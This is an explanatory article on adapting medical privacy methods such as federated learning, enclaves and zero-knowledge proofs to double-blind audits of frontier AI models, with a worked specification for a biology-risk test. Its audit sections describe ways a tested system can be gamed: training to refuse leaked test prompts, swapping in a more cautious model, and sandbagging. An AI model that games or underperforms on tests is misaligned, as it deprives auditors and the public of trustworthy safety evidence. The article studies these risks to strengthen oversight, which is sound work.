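# Auditing frontier AI models with privacy methods developed for medical data

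## Why hospitals compute on data they cannot share, and why AI audits face a similar problem

Privacy-enhancing technologies are methods for computing on information without revealing it to the people who run the computation or read the result. Hospitals and medical researchers use them to train and test artificial intelligence (AI) on patient records that they are not allowed to pool. Auditors of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, have begun to use the same methods because the companies will not hand over their models and the auditors do not want to hand over their tests.

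A hospital that wants software to find tumours in scans needs examples from the full range of anatomies, diseases and scanning machines, but a single hospital rarely sees that range. For a rare disease, it may have too few scans to train a model at all. *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* (2026) describes how a model trained at one clinic may also pick up quirks of that clinic that have nothing to do with the disease. Such a model may then do worse elsewhere. Pooling records across hospitals would help with all of these problems, but *Putting the I in AML*, a 2026 review of AI in leukaemia, lists privacy regulation, institutional governance and competition between institutions as obstacles. Removing patients' names does not overcome them. Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020) point out in *The future of digital health with federated learning*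 that software can rebuild a patient's face from a CT or MRI scan, and that a hospital has no practical way to retrieve copies of its data once it has shared them.

In an AI audit, the secret is the model. A chatbot runs on a large set of learned numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, say that training the most advanced commercial models costs tens of millions of dollars, and that developers also guard weights for national security and to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore usually use such a model through an application programming interface (API), sending a text prompt to the developer's computers and receiving the model's answer. An audit requires more access than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's safety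 and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

Auditors also need to keep their tests secret. Much of the testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers, and a benchmark loses its value once the model has trained on it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student seeing the exam paper in advance. Prompts sent through an API arrive on the developer's machines in readable form, and they can enter later training data as easily by accident as by design. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to log the prompts,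 but the auditor has to take the promise on trust. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, were unwilling to do so, and tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions while holding back the fully private one. Leaking a test may also be dangerous if its questions concern cyberattacks or biological weapons.

AI audits pose what Bucknall and colleagues call a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. Until recently, one side had to accept the risk of exposure. It was usually the auditor, since Trask and colleagues know of no outside body that has received a readable copy of frontier model weights just so that it could keep its own benchmark secret.

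### The methods in plain terms

Federated learning trains one model across several institutions while each keeps its own records. A server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients' records and returns a model update, the resulting change to the weights. The server averages the updates and begins another round. It never sees the records, but Oualha (2025) warns in *SoK*, a survey of privacy methods in AI, that a malicious server can sometimes extract sensitive information from the updates. Secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals the sum of many parties' numbers but none of the individual numbers, reduces this risk by letting the server learn the average update without seeing any one hospital's.

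Secure aggregation is a special case of multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute a result from inputs that each keeps secret. In the textbook example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. Homomorphic encryption also hides inputs, by allowing calculation on data while it stays encrypted. Both methods are slow. Homomorphic encryption requires heavy computation even for simple tasks, and *Putting the I in AML* reports a roughly fifteenfold slowdown in training. Multi-party computation needs less arithmetic, but it is slow because the parties must exchange far more messages.

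An enclave uses hardware to hide inputs. It is an isolated, memory-encrypted environment inside a computer that even the computer's operator cannot look into. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running, so an enclave offers some proof of correctness as well as secrecy. Users must trust the chip's manufacturer, and Oualha notes that attackers can learn secrets from physical traces such as power consumption.

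All of these leave a gap at the other end, because a result can betray the data behind it. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain condition, and a reader already knows the status of all of them but one. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on such inferences, usually by adding random noise to the result. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and a procedure A that computes the published result. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every possible result t,

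P[A(D) = t] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) = t].

One person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.5 the factor is about 1.65, so a reader can learn little about any one person from the result. At ε = 4 the factor is about 55, which is a much weaker guarantee.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. A developer could in principle use one to show that a given answer came from a given model without revealing the weights. To tie the proof to a particular model, the developer can first publish a commitment, which is a short code that fixes a secret value without revealing it. Producing these proofs can take a lot of computation.

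Hospitals have not yet made these methods routine. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, cite a review of 612 healthcare studies of federated learning, of which only 5.2% involved real clinical use. They took part in a three-year federation of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries, where firewall settings alone took weeks and the partners spent months on a common model and a code of conduct. This is the experience of one network under European law, but it is evidence against the idea that auditors can adopt a ready-made system from medicine.

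### A common vocabulary: structured transparency

The methods came from separate fields, and there was no shared way to say which one a given problem needed. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and the privacy-software nonprofit OpenMined, proposed one in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They use "structured transparency" to mean that a system enforces agreed rules about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. In their examples, a secret ballot lets the public learn the count without learning how anyone voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog can signal that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

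They traced the difficulty of arranging such flows to three problems, and several of the same group added the edit problem in 2023.

- The copy problem: whoever receives information can pass it on or misuse it, and the sender has no technical means of stopping this. Weights are an extreme case.
- The bundling problem: one fact often comes attached to others. A driving licence that proves a customer's age to a barman also shows the customer's name and address, and cutting out the date of birth would not help, because the barman could not trust the scrap.
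- The edit problem: the holder of information can alter it before passing it on. A company might have one version of a model audited and deliver another.
- The recursive oversight problem: an overseer who may look at everything becomes a new party that could misuse it, and someone then has to watch the overseer.

They counter these with five components, which they illustrate with the example of a letter sent by post. The last column lists example tools, and several methods could fit in more than one row.

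| Component | What it guarantees | In the letter | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the information cannot read it | The envelope | Federated learning, multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption, enclaves |
| Output privacy | Recipients cannot work back from the result to the inputs | Private details that the writer leaves out | Differential privacy |
| Input verification | Recipients can check where the inputs came from, or that they have a stated property | The signature | Digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs |
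| Output verification | Recipients can check that the computation ran as agreed | The wax seal | Attestation, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Flow governance | Only the agreed parties can permit or change the use of the information | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows | Multi-party computation, rules for joint approval |

A medical researcher who wants to test a neural network on a hospital's MRI scans may need most of the properties in the table. Input privacy lets the hospital answer without sharing the scans, and output privacy stops the researcher from reconstructing a patient's data from the answer. If the hospital and researcher are competitors, the researcher may also want output verification, to be sure that the hospital ran the requested computation in full. Privacy and verification are in tension here, because the usual way to check a calculation is to look at its inputs.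 The framework does not assess whether an information flow is good. Its inventors acknowledge that someone could use flawless encryption to build a system for manipulating people.

### From hospital images to recommender systems

OpenMined had been working on software for such flows since its founding in 2017. *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* (Ryffel, Trask and colleagues, 2018) introduced its library, PySyft, which combined federated learning, multi-party computation and differential privacy. One of the paper's examples was hospitals contributing medical images to train a model. The early version was a proof of concept and could not detect participants who cheated. Training a small network on a standard set of housing data took 10.1 seconds, about 46 times as long as the 0.22 seconds it took in PyTorch, the deep-learning library PySyft was built on. On a diabetes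 dataset of 768 rows, differential privacy lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 67.1% at a loose setting (ε = 4) and to 60.6% at a strict one (ε = 0.5).

PySyft's workflow today centres on remote execution. A researcher writes code against mock data, and if the owner approves the code, they run it on the real asset. Mock data has the same structure as the real records but none of their content. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), a comparison of tools for medical research, describes the researcher's submission as a "code request" that nobody can alter afterwards and that the data's owner can accept or refuse.

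This way of working reached AI oversight through social media. In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Governments and online companies responded with the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments on terrorist and violent extremist content that included reviewing how algorithms may steer users towards it. Outside researchers could hardly help with that review, because the necessary records contained users' personal data and the platforms' trade secrets. In September 2022 the Call's leaders announced an Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, whose partners included New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter. OpenMined began building the tools for it.

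A UK government case study of the project, *OpenMined*, explains why the group wanted an alternative to the usual ways of auditing a model. An auditor who takes a copy of the model needs large computers to run it, and the copy may come to differ from the version in use. Auditing on the company's premises limits who can do the audit and when. If the company builds an API for the audit, the company decides which questions auditors can use it to answer.

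*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a study at Dailymotion, a French video platform. Dailymotion loaded a dataset onto a secure server and gave the researchers mock data to practise on. The dataset linked each video's title and tags to how strongly Dailymotion's algorithm recommended the video. The researchers proposed testing whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and sent their code with an explanation of the method. Dailymotion reviewed both and let the code run. Without seeing the real data, the researchers found no disproportionate amplification of highly suggestive content. By the time this phase of the project ended in November 2023, four outside researchers had sent queries to Dailymotion and LinkedIn. The software, PySyft, enforced a differential-privacy budget that the platforms had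 set.

The government case study concludes from this that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". Work by four researchers at two willing companies is too little evidence for that conclusion. The platforms could refuse any question, which is why Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop. PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. The researchers had logs of what the recommenders had done but no access to the recommenders themselves. Dailymotion also read the researchers' code in advance, which did no harm in a study of video tags but would be unacceptable to an auditor with a secret benchmark.

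### How far the comparison with medicine holds

While the project was still under way, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) explicitly linked AI audits to medicine's methods in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Of the uses they considered, they called external scrutiny of frontier models "most analogous" to federated learning. Hospitals in a federation run computations where the records are held, and an auditor's test can similarly run where the model is held, so outsiders get results without a copy of the records or the model. They also applied the five components to the audit. Input verification, for instance, would let a developer prove which version of a model the auditor had tested, and output verification would show that the developer had not altered the auditor's code.

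Their account focuses mainly on the developer's side. They write that API access solves the copy and bundling problems, which is largely true for the weights, because the developer keeps the model and returns only answers. But the developer can still read the auditor's questions. Two years later, Bucknall and colleagues surveyed the available methods and found that hardly anyone had considered the auditor's privacy. OpenMined's later trials addressed this, first in a 2024 rehearsal on public material and then in a 2026 test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that hid the weights from the auditor and the prompts from the developer. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents the Gemini test as the outcome of nearly a decade of work on PySyft.

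The analogy also fails because medical federations and frontier audits protect different things, which matters for every method in the list. A medical federation protects many owners' records and shares one model among all of them. The hospitals that train a brain-tumour model together, for example, each receive that model. Rieke and colleagues count it as an advantage that the model moves to the data, because bulky scans can then stay where they are. In a frontier audit, the model is what needs protection, so a developer who sent it out for local testing, as a federation's server does in every round, would immediately give away the secret.

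Some of the protection hospitals get also depends on having many participants or records. Secure aggregation hides one hospital's figure among those of many, but if only two parties contribute, either can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about one record in a large collection, but a model's weights are not such a record. Hospitals that train a model together also mostly want the same thing from it, whereas a developer has a stake in the audit score. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this gives the developer a reason to present one version of a model for testing and sell another. An auditor therefore needs evidence of which model produced the answers, as well as any assurance that the questions stayed secret.

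## Specifying the audit: what each party hides, what must be proved and who has authority

An audit in which both sides have secrets starts with a written specification, which the developer and the auditor agree on before choosing any technology. It lists each party's secrets, the claims to be proved, and the results that may leave the test. It also includes a threat model, which states who might try to learn or alter what. Parties who skip the specification can easily choose the wrong protection, because a method that hides the weights perfectly may give no evidence that the developer tested the right model.

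In a hypothetical case, an auditor has written 1,000 prompts, each with a reference answer, to test whether a chatbot would give its customers dangerous help with biology. The model is closed, meaning that the developer sells access to it but keeps the weights. The developer will not share them with the auditor, and the auditor will not show the developer the prompts.

### The parties and their secrets

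Bucknall and colleagues define this kind of standoff with sets. Let P₁ be the information that the developer wants to keep private and R₁ what it needs from the auditor. Let P₂ and R₂ be the corresponding sets for the auditor. If P₁ and R₂ overlap, the auditor needs something that the developer wants to hide. If P₂ and R₁ overlap, the developer needs something that the auditor wants to hide. The privacy problem is mutual when both pairs overlap.

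An auditor may want to see the weights, the training data, or a version of the model without safeguards, all of which the developer has commercial or legal reasons to hide. The probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word would make the auditor's test results more precise, but even these can reveal details of the model's internal structure.

The second overlap arises because the developer needs to know that the auditor is staying within agreed limits and handling sensitive material securely. The easiest way to check is to watch everything the auditor does, which includes reading prompts the developer has no real need to see. If a technical barrier enforced the limits, the developer would have much less reason to watch.

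A real audit usually involves more than these two parties.

| Party | What it wants to hide | Whom it does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, training methods and data, details of safeguards | The auditor and the cloud host, who might copy the weights; rivals who use the same auditor |
| Auditor | Prompts, reference answers, scoring method | The developer, who might read the prompts or swap the model; the cloud host, who might also read the prompts |
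| Cloud host, which rents out the computers | Its security arrangements and its other customers' data | The developer's and auditor's software, which might attack its machines |
| Chip maker, whose hardware may isolate the test | The keys behind its chips' attestations | Anyone who can handle the chips |
| Regulator | Its lines of inquiry and other companies' files | The developer, who might mislead it; an auditor who depends on the developer for income |
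| Data owners, who supplied material for training or for the test | Personal, medical or licensed records | Everyone who processes the records |

One company may fill two of these rows. A developer that owns its data centres is also the cloud host, so nobody independent controls the machines. Parties may also collude. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, because an auditor may expect future work to depend on favourable findings even if its current fee does not. A sceptical regulator may therefore want evidence that would be reliable even if the developer and the auditor were both lying.

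### Keeping a secret and proving a result

An audit can keep secret information hidden without showing that the stated test ran on the stated model, and vice versa. In the biology test, the developer might receive the prompts in a form it cannot read and run them on a more cautious model than the one it sells. The prompts would stay secret, but the score would be worthless because it came from a different model. If the auditor instead watched the developer's engineers load the model, the auditor would have fair evidence of which model ran, but the engineers could read every prompt.

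The available methods differ in what they hide and what they prove. With homomorphic encryption, the developer can compute on prompts it cannot read, but the encryption alone does not show which weights the developer used. A zero-knowledge proof can show this if the developer has published a commitment to the weights. But the developer ordinarily sees the prompts, because it has to run them through the model to make the proof. Bucknall and colleagues found that two published designs for auditing with such proofs assumed the developer could see all of the audit. Remote execution protects the model but exposes the auditor's code.

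An enclave with attestation can support both claims if everyone trusts the chip maker and the attestation covers the weights as well as the software. How the enclave is set up determines what it hides. In OpenMined's 2024 rehearsal, for example, the auditor could not see the model's weights but could see its architecture, which many developers would consider a trade secret.

The parties also have to agree on what "the stated test" includes. A developer could run the right model and still change the result by skipping prompts, altering the settings or adding a filter. The specification should therefore fix the model version, the safeguards in force, the number of attempts at each prompt and the program that scores the answers. An arbitrary serial number can identify the version without revealing anything about the model, as long as it always refers to the same weights.

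### Why the auditor needs secrecy too

Trask and colleagues cite a study that found that contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, is common. The size of the resulting error in any one test depends on how much has leaked and what the model has learned from it, so counting the affected models does not show how large that error is.

The biology test shows how large the error could be. Suppose the model would give usable help on 30% of the 1,000 prompts if none had leaked, but 200 have leaked along with their reference answers. If the model has memorised those 200, it gives usable help on all of them and on 30% of the other 800. Its score rises from 300 to 440, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

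A developer who wanted a good result would do the opposite and train the model to refuse the 200 prompts it had seen. The score would fall to 240, but a customer who worded the same request differently would still get help. An auditor who saw only the total could not detect either change.

A developer can train to the test without knowing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. If its developer knows that the auditor will measure only the share of true cases it catches, the developer can raise that share by making the classifier flag more items. They also cite Volkswagen, whose cars used steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect an official emissions test, and had less effective emission controls outside it. An AI developer would not need such a detector, since it usually knows when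 a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

Biology tests also need secrecy because the test itself may be dangerous. A prompt that probes for expert knowledge of a pathogen may contain some of that knowledge, and the reference answer will contain more. The better the test, the more harm a leak could do. This is a reason to hide the prompts from anyone who might otherwise read them, including a cloud host with no interest in the score.

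One reasonable objection to secret tests is that the public cannot judge a test it cannot see. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for auditors to be transparent about their methods, their findings and the access they had. Most of this is compatible with secret prompts, since an auditor can still publish how it wrote and scored them. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for auditors whose work the public cannot inspect.

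The other objection is that secrecy makes tests worse, because the developer knows its model best. After an early audit of one of its models by ARC, now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can give auditors more information about the model without seeing the test, and that independence is worth some duplicated effort. This seems right for the biology test, because the developer could explain beforehand how to get the best answers from the model without seeing the 1,000 prompts.

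### What a contract can do

Contracts may already give the auditor enough protection. Companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. In a merger, a "clean team" may read confidential files on condition that its members stay out of decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements for AI audits, backed by liability for breaches and professional sanctions. Some developers also offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep their prompts. Contracts need no special hardware and work with any kind of test. They are probably the best choice for an auditor who plans to use a set of harmless questions once and then publish them.

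But the auditor cannot check whether the developer has kept the promise. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether zero-retention terms apply to outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that a developer was following them. The only sign of a breach might be an odd score on a later model. Even if the auditor could prove a breach, damages would not make the questions secret again. A contract also does little to prevent accidents, such as an engineer leaving logging switched on. While audits remain voluntary, a developer that dislikes the proposed terms can refuse the audit.

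This matters more the longer a secret has to last. One unnoticed copy of the 1,000 biology prompts does much more harm if the auditor means to use them for years, on models from several developers. The specification should therefore give each secret an expiry date and describe the harm a leak would do.

### How much access the audit needs

The specification must also set how deeply the auditor may examine the model and the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with the auditor relying less on the company's own claims at each higher level.

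| Level | Length and cost | Typical access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Prompts to several versions of the model, next-word scores, safety filters on or off, some internal documents | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, interviews across the company | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
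| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The weights of all models, training data, continuous monitoring, any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

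They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

The biology test belongs at AAL-1, where auditors run private sets of questions about dangerous abilities. Better secrecy would not move it to a higher level, because even if an enclave hid the prompts and proved which model answered them, the developer might still have a more capable model that it never mentioned. At AAL-2 the auditor would also look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and reproduce some of the developer's evaluations to check that it ran them as described.

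Higher levels increase the need for privacy methods because the auditor sees more material worth stealing. Brundage and colleagues made better protection of intellectual property a condition for AAL-2. They want sensitive tests to run in secure environments where the auditor cannot take material out and the company can neither observe nor influence the test. Proof from the hardware becomes standard only at AAL-4, where the auditor assumes the company may be trying hard to cheat.

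### Who can demand an audit at the end of 2026

In the United States, six companies have promised to hire auditors, but no law requires them to. Their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the accord commits each company to four layers of checks. The company runs internal controls on risks such as biosecurity, and an internal team checks them. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and an independent committee of the board oversees the other layers.

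SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The White House announced these dates on 3 December, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that it sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

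The specification has to settle much that the accord leaves open. An auditor could assess a company's biosecurity controls by reading the company's own test records, without running a private test. The wording that Webindia123 reports does not give the auditor a particular level of access or the right to keep its questions secret. It also does not mention confidential computation, so an auditor who wants an enclave will have to negotiate for one.

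*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and to appoint independent experts to do the work. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

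*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission may ask for access to a model through an API, and for access to its source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. This access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. Before the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts between the expert and the developers over at least the previous 12 months and assess the expert's security arrangements.

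The regulation also lets the Commission, as auditor, order a developer to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This gives a zero-logging term the force of law, and a developer has much more to fear from breaking it than from breaking a contract. But the order does not provide technical proof that the logs are off.

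The provisions on access and experts do not mention enclaves or cryptography. They require the Commission to specify the technical means of access, so it could presumably ask for an enclave. A developer would find it harder to insist on one, because the regulation forbids technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and an enclave that released only a score might have that effect.

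Bucknall and colleagues warned in 2025 that a badly drafted legal duty could reverse the usual imbalance and put the developer's security at risk. A power to demand the weights makes that concern more concrete. The Commission's first formal step was milder: on 24 August the EU's AI Office sent developers requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

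The clearest official recognition of confidential computation is a research agreement between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and OpenMined, which NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced on 27 March. They will study how to evaluate AI when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, using PySyft among other tools. CAISI expects the results to inform voluntary standards. The agreement does not commit CAISI to conducting audits or oblige developers to accept them, but a published standard would give auditors something to cite when they negotiate.

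### A specification for the biology test

Suppose the developer has hired the auditor under the accord, the test will run on a cloud host's machines, and a government laboratory has lent the auditor 100 of the 1,000 prompts. The central claim might read: "The version on sale on 1 December, with its usual safeguards and settings, received each of the 1,000 prompts once, and the agreed scoring program counted N answers as usable help." The parties could fill in the rest as follows.

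| Party | Secrets | Claims it needs proved | Permitted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, details of safeguards | The auditor's program releases only the agreed results | The total and five topic scores |
| Auditor | Prompts, reference answers, scoring program | The central claim; nobody else could read the prompts or the answers | The same scores, the number of prompts that failed to run, and 50 answers chosen at random |
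| Government laboratory | Its 100 prompts | Nobody but the auditor could read them | Confirmation that the test ran |
| Cloud host | Other customers' data | The test cannot reach its other machines | Running time and memory use, for billing |
| Regulator | None in this test | The central claim, from evidence it can check for itself | The total, its margin of error and the number of runs |

The central claim refers to the version on sale because the question is about customers. If the auditor wanted to know the most the model could do, the claim would have to refer to a version without safeguards, and the developer would have another secret to protect.

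The model's answers are on the list because the developer could work out many of the prompts from them, so the auditor must keep them from the developer. The auditor needs to see the 50 answers to check that the scoring program works properly. The developer loses little by allowing this, since any customer can obtain answers from this model.

The developer worries that a malicious program could hide pieces of the weights in its output. Limiting the output's size makes this much less of a threat. A total between 0 and 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. Five topic scores between 0 and 200 can carry about 38 bits. Fifty answers of up to 2,000 plain characters each could carry 100 kilobytes, which is still tiny compared with the many gigabytes of a frontier model's weights.

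The scores also have a margin of error. If the model gives usable help on a share p of n prompts, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), assuming that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter. For 300 out of 1,000 prompts, the margin is 2.8 percentage points. For a topic with 200 prompts and the same rate, it is about 6 points, so a small difference between topics could be due to chance.

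The parties also need a rule for repeat runs, because a developer who could run the test as often as it liked might adjust the model until the score fell, even without seeing the prompts. They could allow one run per model version, with a repeat only after a technical failure, and report every attempt. They should also agree on what happens if the developer stops the test or withholds the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that someone independent settle disputes over whether a justification is adequate.

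## Training a shared model across institutions: federated learning

Federated learning produces a new model, so it differs from an audit of an existing one, although Bluemke and colleagues likened it to outside scrutiny of a frontier model. Developers and auditors could still use federated learning to build some of the tools an audit relies on, such as a program that detects attempts at misuse.

### Federated averaging, step by step

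McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed the standard algorithm, federated averaging, for mobile phones. What people type and photograph could improve a keyboard or a photo app, but much of it is too private to collect. Hospitals use the same algorithm with institutions in place of phones:

1. A server sends the current model to each institution.
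2. Each institution trains the model on its own records. It works through them in small batches, and after each batch it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's errors.
3. Each institution returns its model update and the number of records it used.
4. The server averages the updates, giving each institution influence in proportion to its number of records.
5. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins. The institutions stop when further rounds bring no improvement.

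Suppose there are K institutions. Institution k has nₖ records, all of them together have n, and wₖ stands for the weights that institution k has after its local training. The new shared weights are

w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K.

For example, three hospitals have 100, 300 and 600 scans. After training, one weight in the model is 0.2 at the first hospital, 0.4 at the second and 0.5 at the third. The server weights each value by the hospital's share of the scans, so the new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. A plain average would be about 0.37, which is further from the largest hospital's value. The hospitals can also send just the changes. If the weight was 0.3 at the start of the round, they send −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2. The weighted average of these changes is +0.14, which again gives 0.44. The server does the same for every weight in the model.

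Averaging two neural networks often does not produce a good one. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did much better on the full set of images than either network alone. This is why the server sends every institution the same model at the start of each round.

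The institutions also have to choose how long to train between exchanges. If they averaged after every small step, they would spend most of their time sending updates. McMahan and colleagues let each participant take many steps before averaging, which cut the number of exchanges by a factor of 10 to 100.

### The brain-tumour federation

The best-known medical example concerns glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer with an incidence of about 3 per 100,000 people. Surgeons and radiotherapists need to know where the tumour ends, but few hospitals see enough cases to train a model to outline it. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained one on data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents.

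Sixteen of those sites had already contributed 231 cases to a public collection, which the organisers used to train a starting model. Another 49 sites, with 5,493 patients, then improved it by federated averaging. The other six, with 590 patients, took no part in the training, so the organisers could test the finished model on scans from hospitals it had not been trained on. Each of the 49 training sites also set aside a fifth of its cases for testing.

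The reported 33% improvement over the starting model is for the tumour core, the part that surgeons may remove. The organisers measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when the model's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap.

| Region | Starting model's score at participating sites | Improvement at participating sites | Improvement at the six unseen sites |
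|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour (the part that lights up with contrast dye) | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour, including swelling | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

A 33% rise from 0.62 gives a score of about 0.82. The 27% figure for unseen sites is more relevant to a hospital considering the model. The paper is also inconsistent about the whole tumour, giving 23% in its abstract and 16% in its results section.

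The baseline was trained on only 231 cases, so the 33% mostly measures the value of more data. It does not compare federated training with training on the same scans pooled in one place, because the hospitals could not pool them. Some of the same researchers had compared the two methods in earlier simulations of this task and found almost identical performance.

A preliminary federation of 35 sites and 2,471 patients had already produced most of the gain. The final model was trained on data from more than twice as many patients, but it was not significantly better on a test set from the unseen sites. It also did not significantly outperform a combination of four models that the largest sites had each trained alone. Those four sites were specialist cancer centres that had all begun with the public starting model, so their result may not hold for ordinary hospitals.

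Coordinating the sites took a lot of work. Information-security officers interviewed the organisers and reviewed the source code. The organisers found a technical lead at each site, assessed its computers and tested its network connection. Every site used the same procedure to put its scans into a common format. The organisers asked expert neuroradiologists to follow a written protocol, which showed common mistakes, when correcting automatically drawn outlines. The sites then connected to a server at the University of Pennsylvania, which averaged their updates inside an enclave. The organisers stopped after 73 rounds because they had seen no meaningful change since round 42.

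One site, with 46 patients, supplied wrong outlines. The organisers discovered this only after training, when they looked for sites where the shared model scored badly. They think the error did little harm because the site was small, but they do not know how much better the model would have been without it.

### How many federations are real

Shi, Li and Cai (2026) reviewed 68 studies in *Federated learning in cancer imaging* and found only six that trained a model across real, separate institutions. The others simulated a federation, either by splitting a dataset into artificial sites or by keeping each hospital's data separate within the simulation. Only 12 of the 68 tested their model on data from an outside institution or an independent dataset. In ordinary federated averaging, every round has to wait for the slowest site. The review describes a melanoma project whose experiments took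 several days, partly because the sites' computers differed so much in speed.

Heart research looks somewhat better. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a June 2026 review of 22 studies, found that nine used real data from several sites and eight relied mainly on simulation. Six tested the model at a held-out site or on external data. Some of the people behind the brain-tumour federation have gone back to simulation for part of their work. *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (Linardos, Pati and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to find better ways of averaging, in which the "sites" were partitions of a dataset on one machine.

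These figures describe how researchers trained their models, not how many of the models doctors now use. The 5.2% in real clinical use that Peltonen and Chomutare cite is a closer measure of that. An auditor should therefore treat federated learning as a method that has worked in some demanding trials but that few institutions have experience running.

### What model updates can reveal

A model update depends on the records used to compute it, so it can reveal information about them. McMahan and colleagues noted this when they introduced federated learning. In a simple model with a separate weight for each word, the weights that change reveal exactly which words a user has typed. In a larger network, each weight reflects many features of many records, so individual records are harder to recover, but recovery is sometimes still possible.

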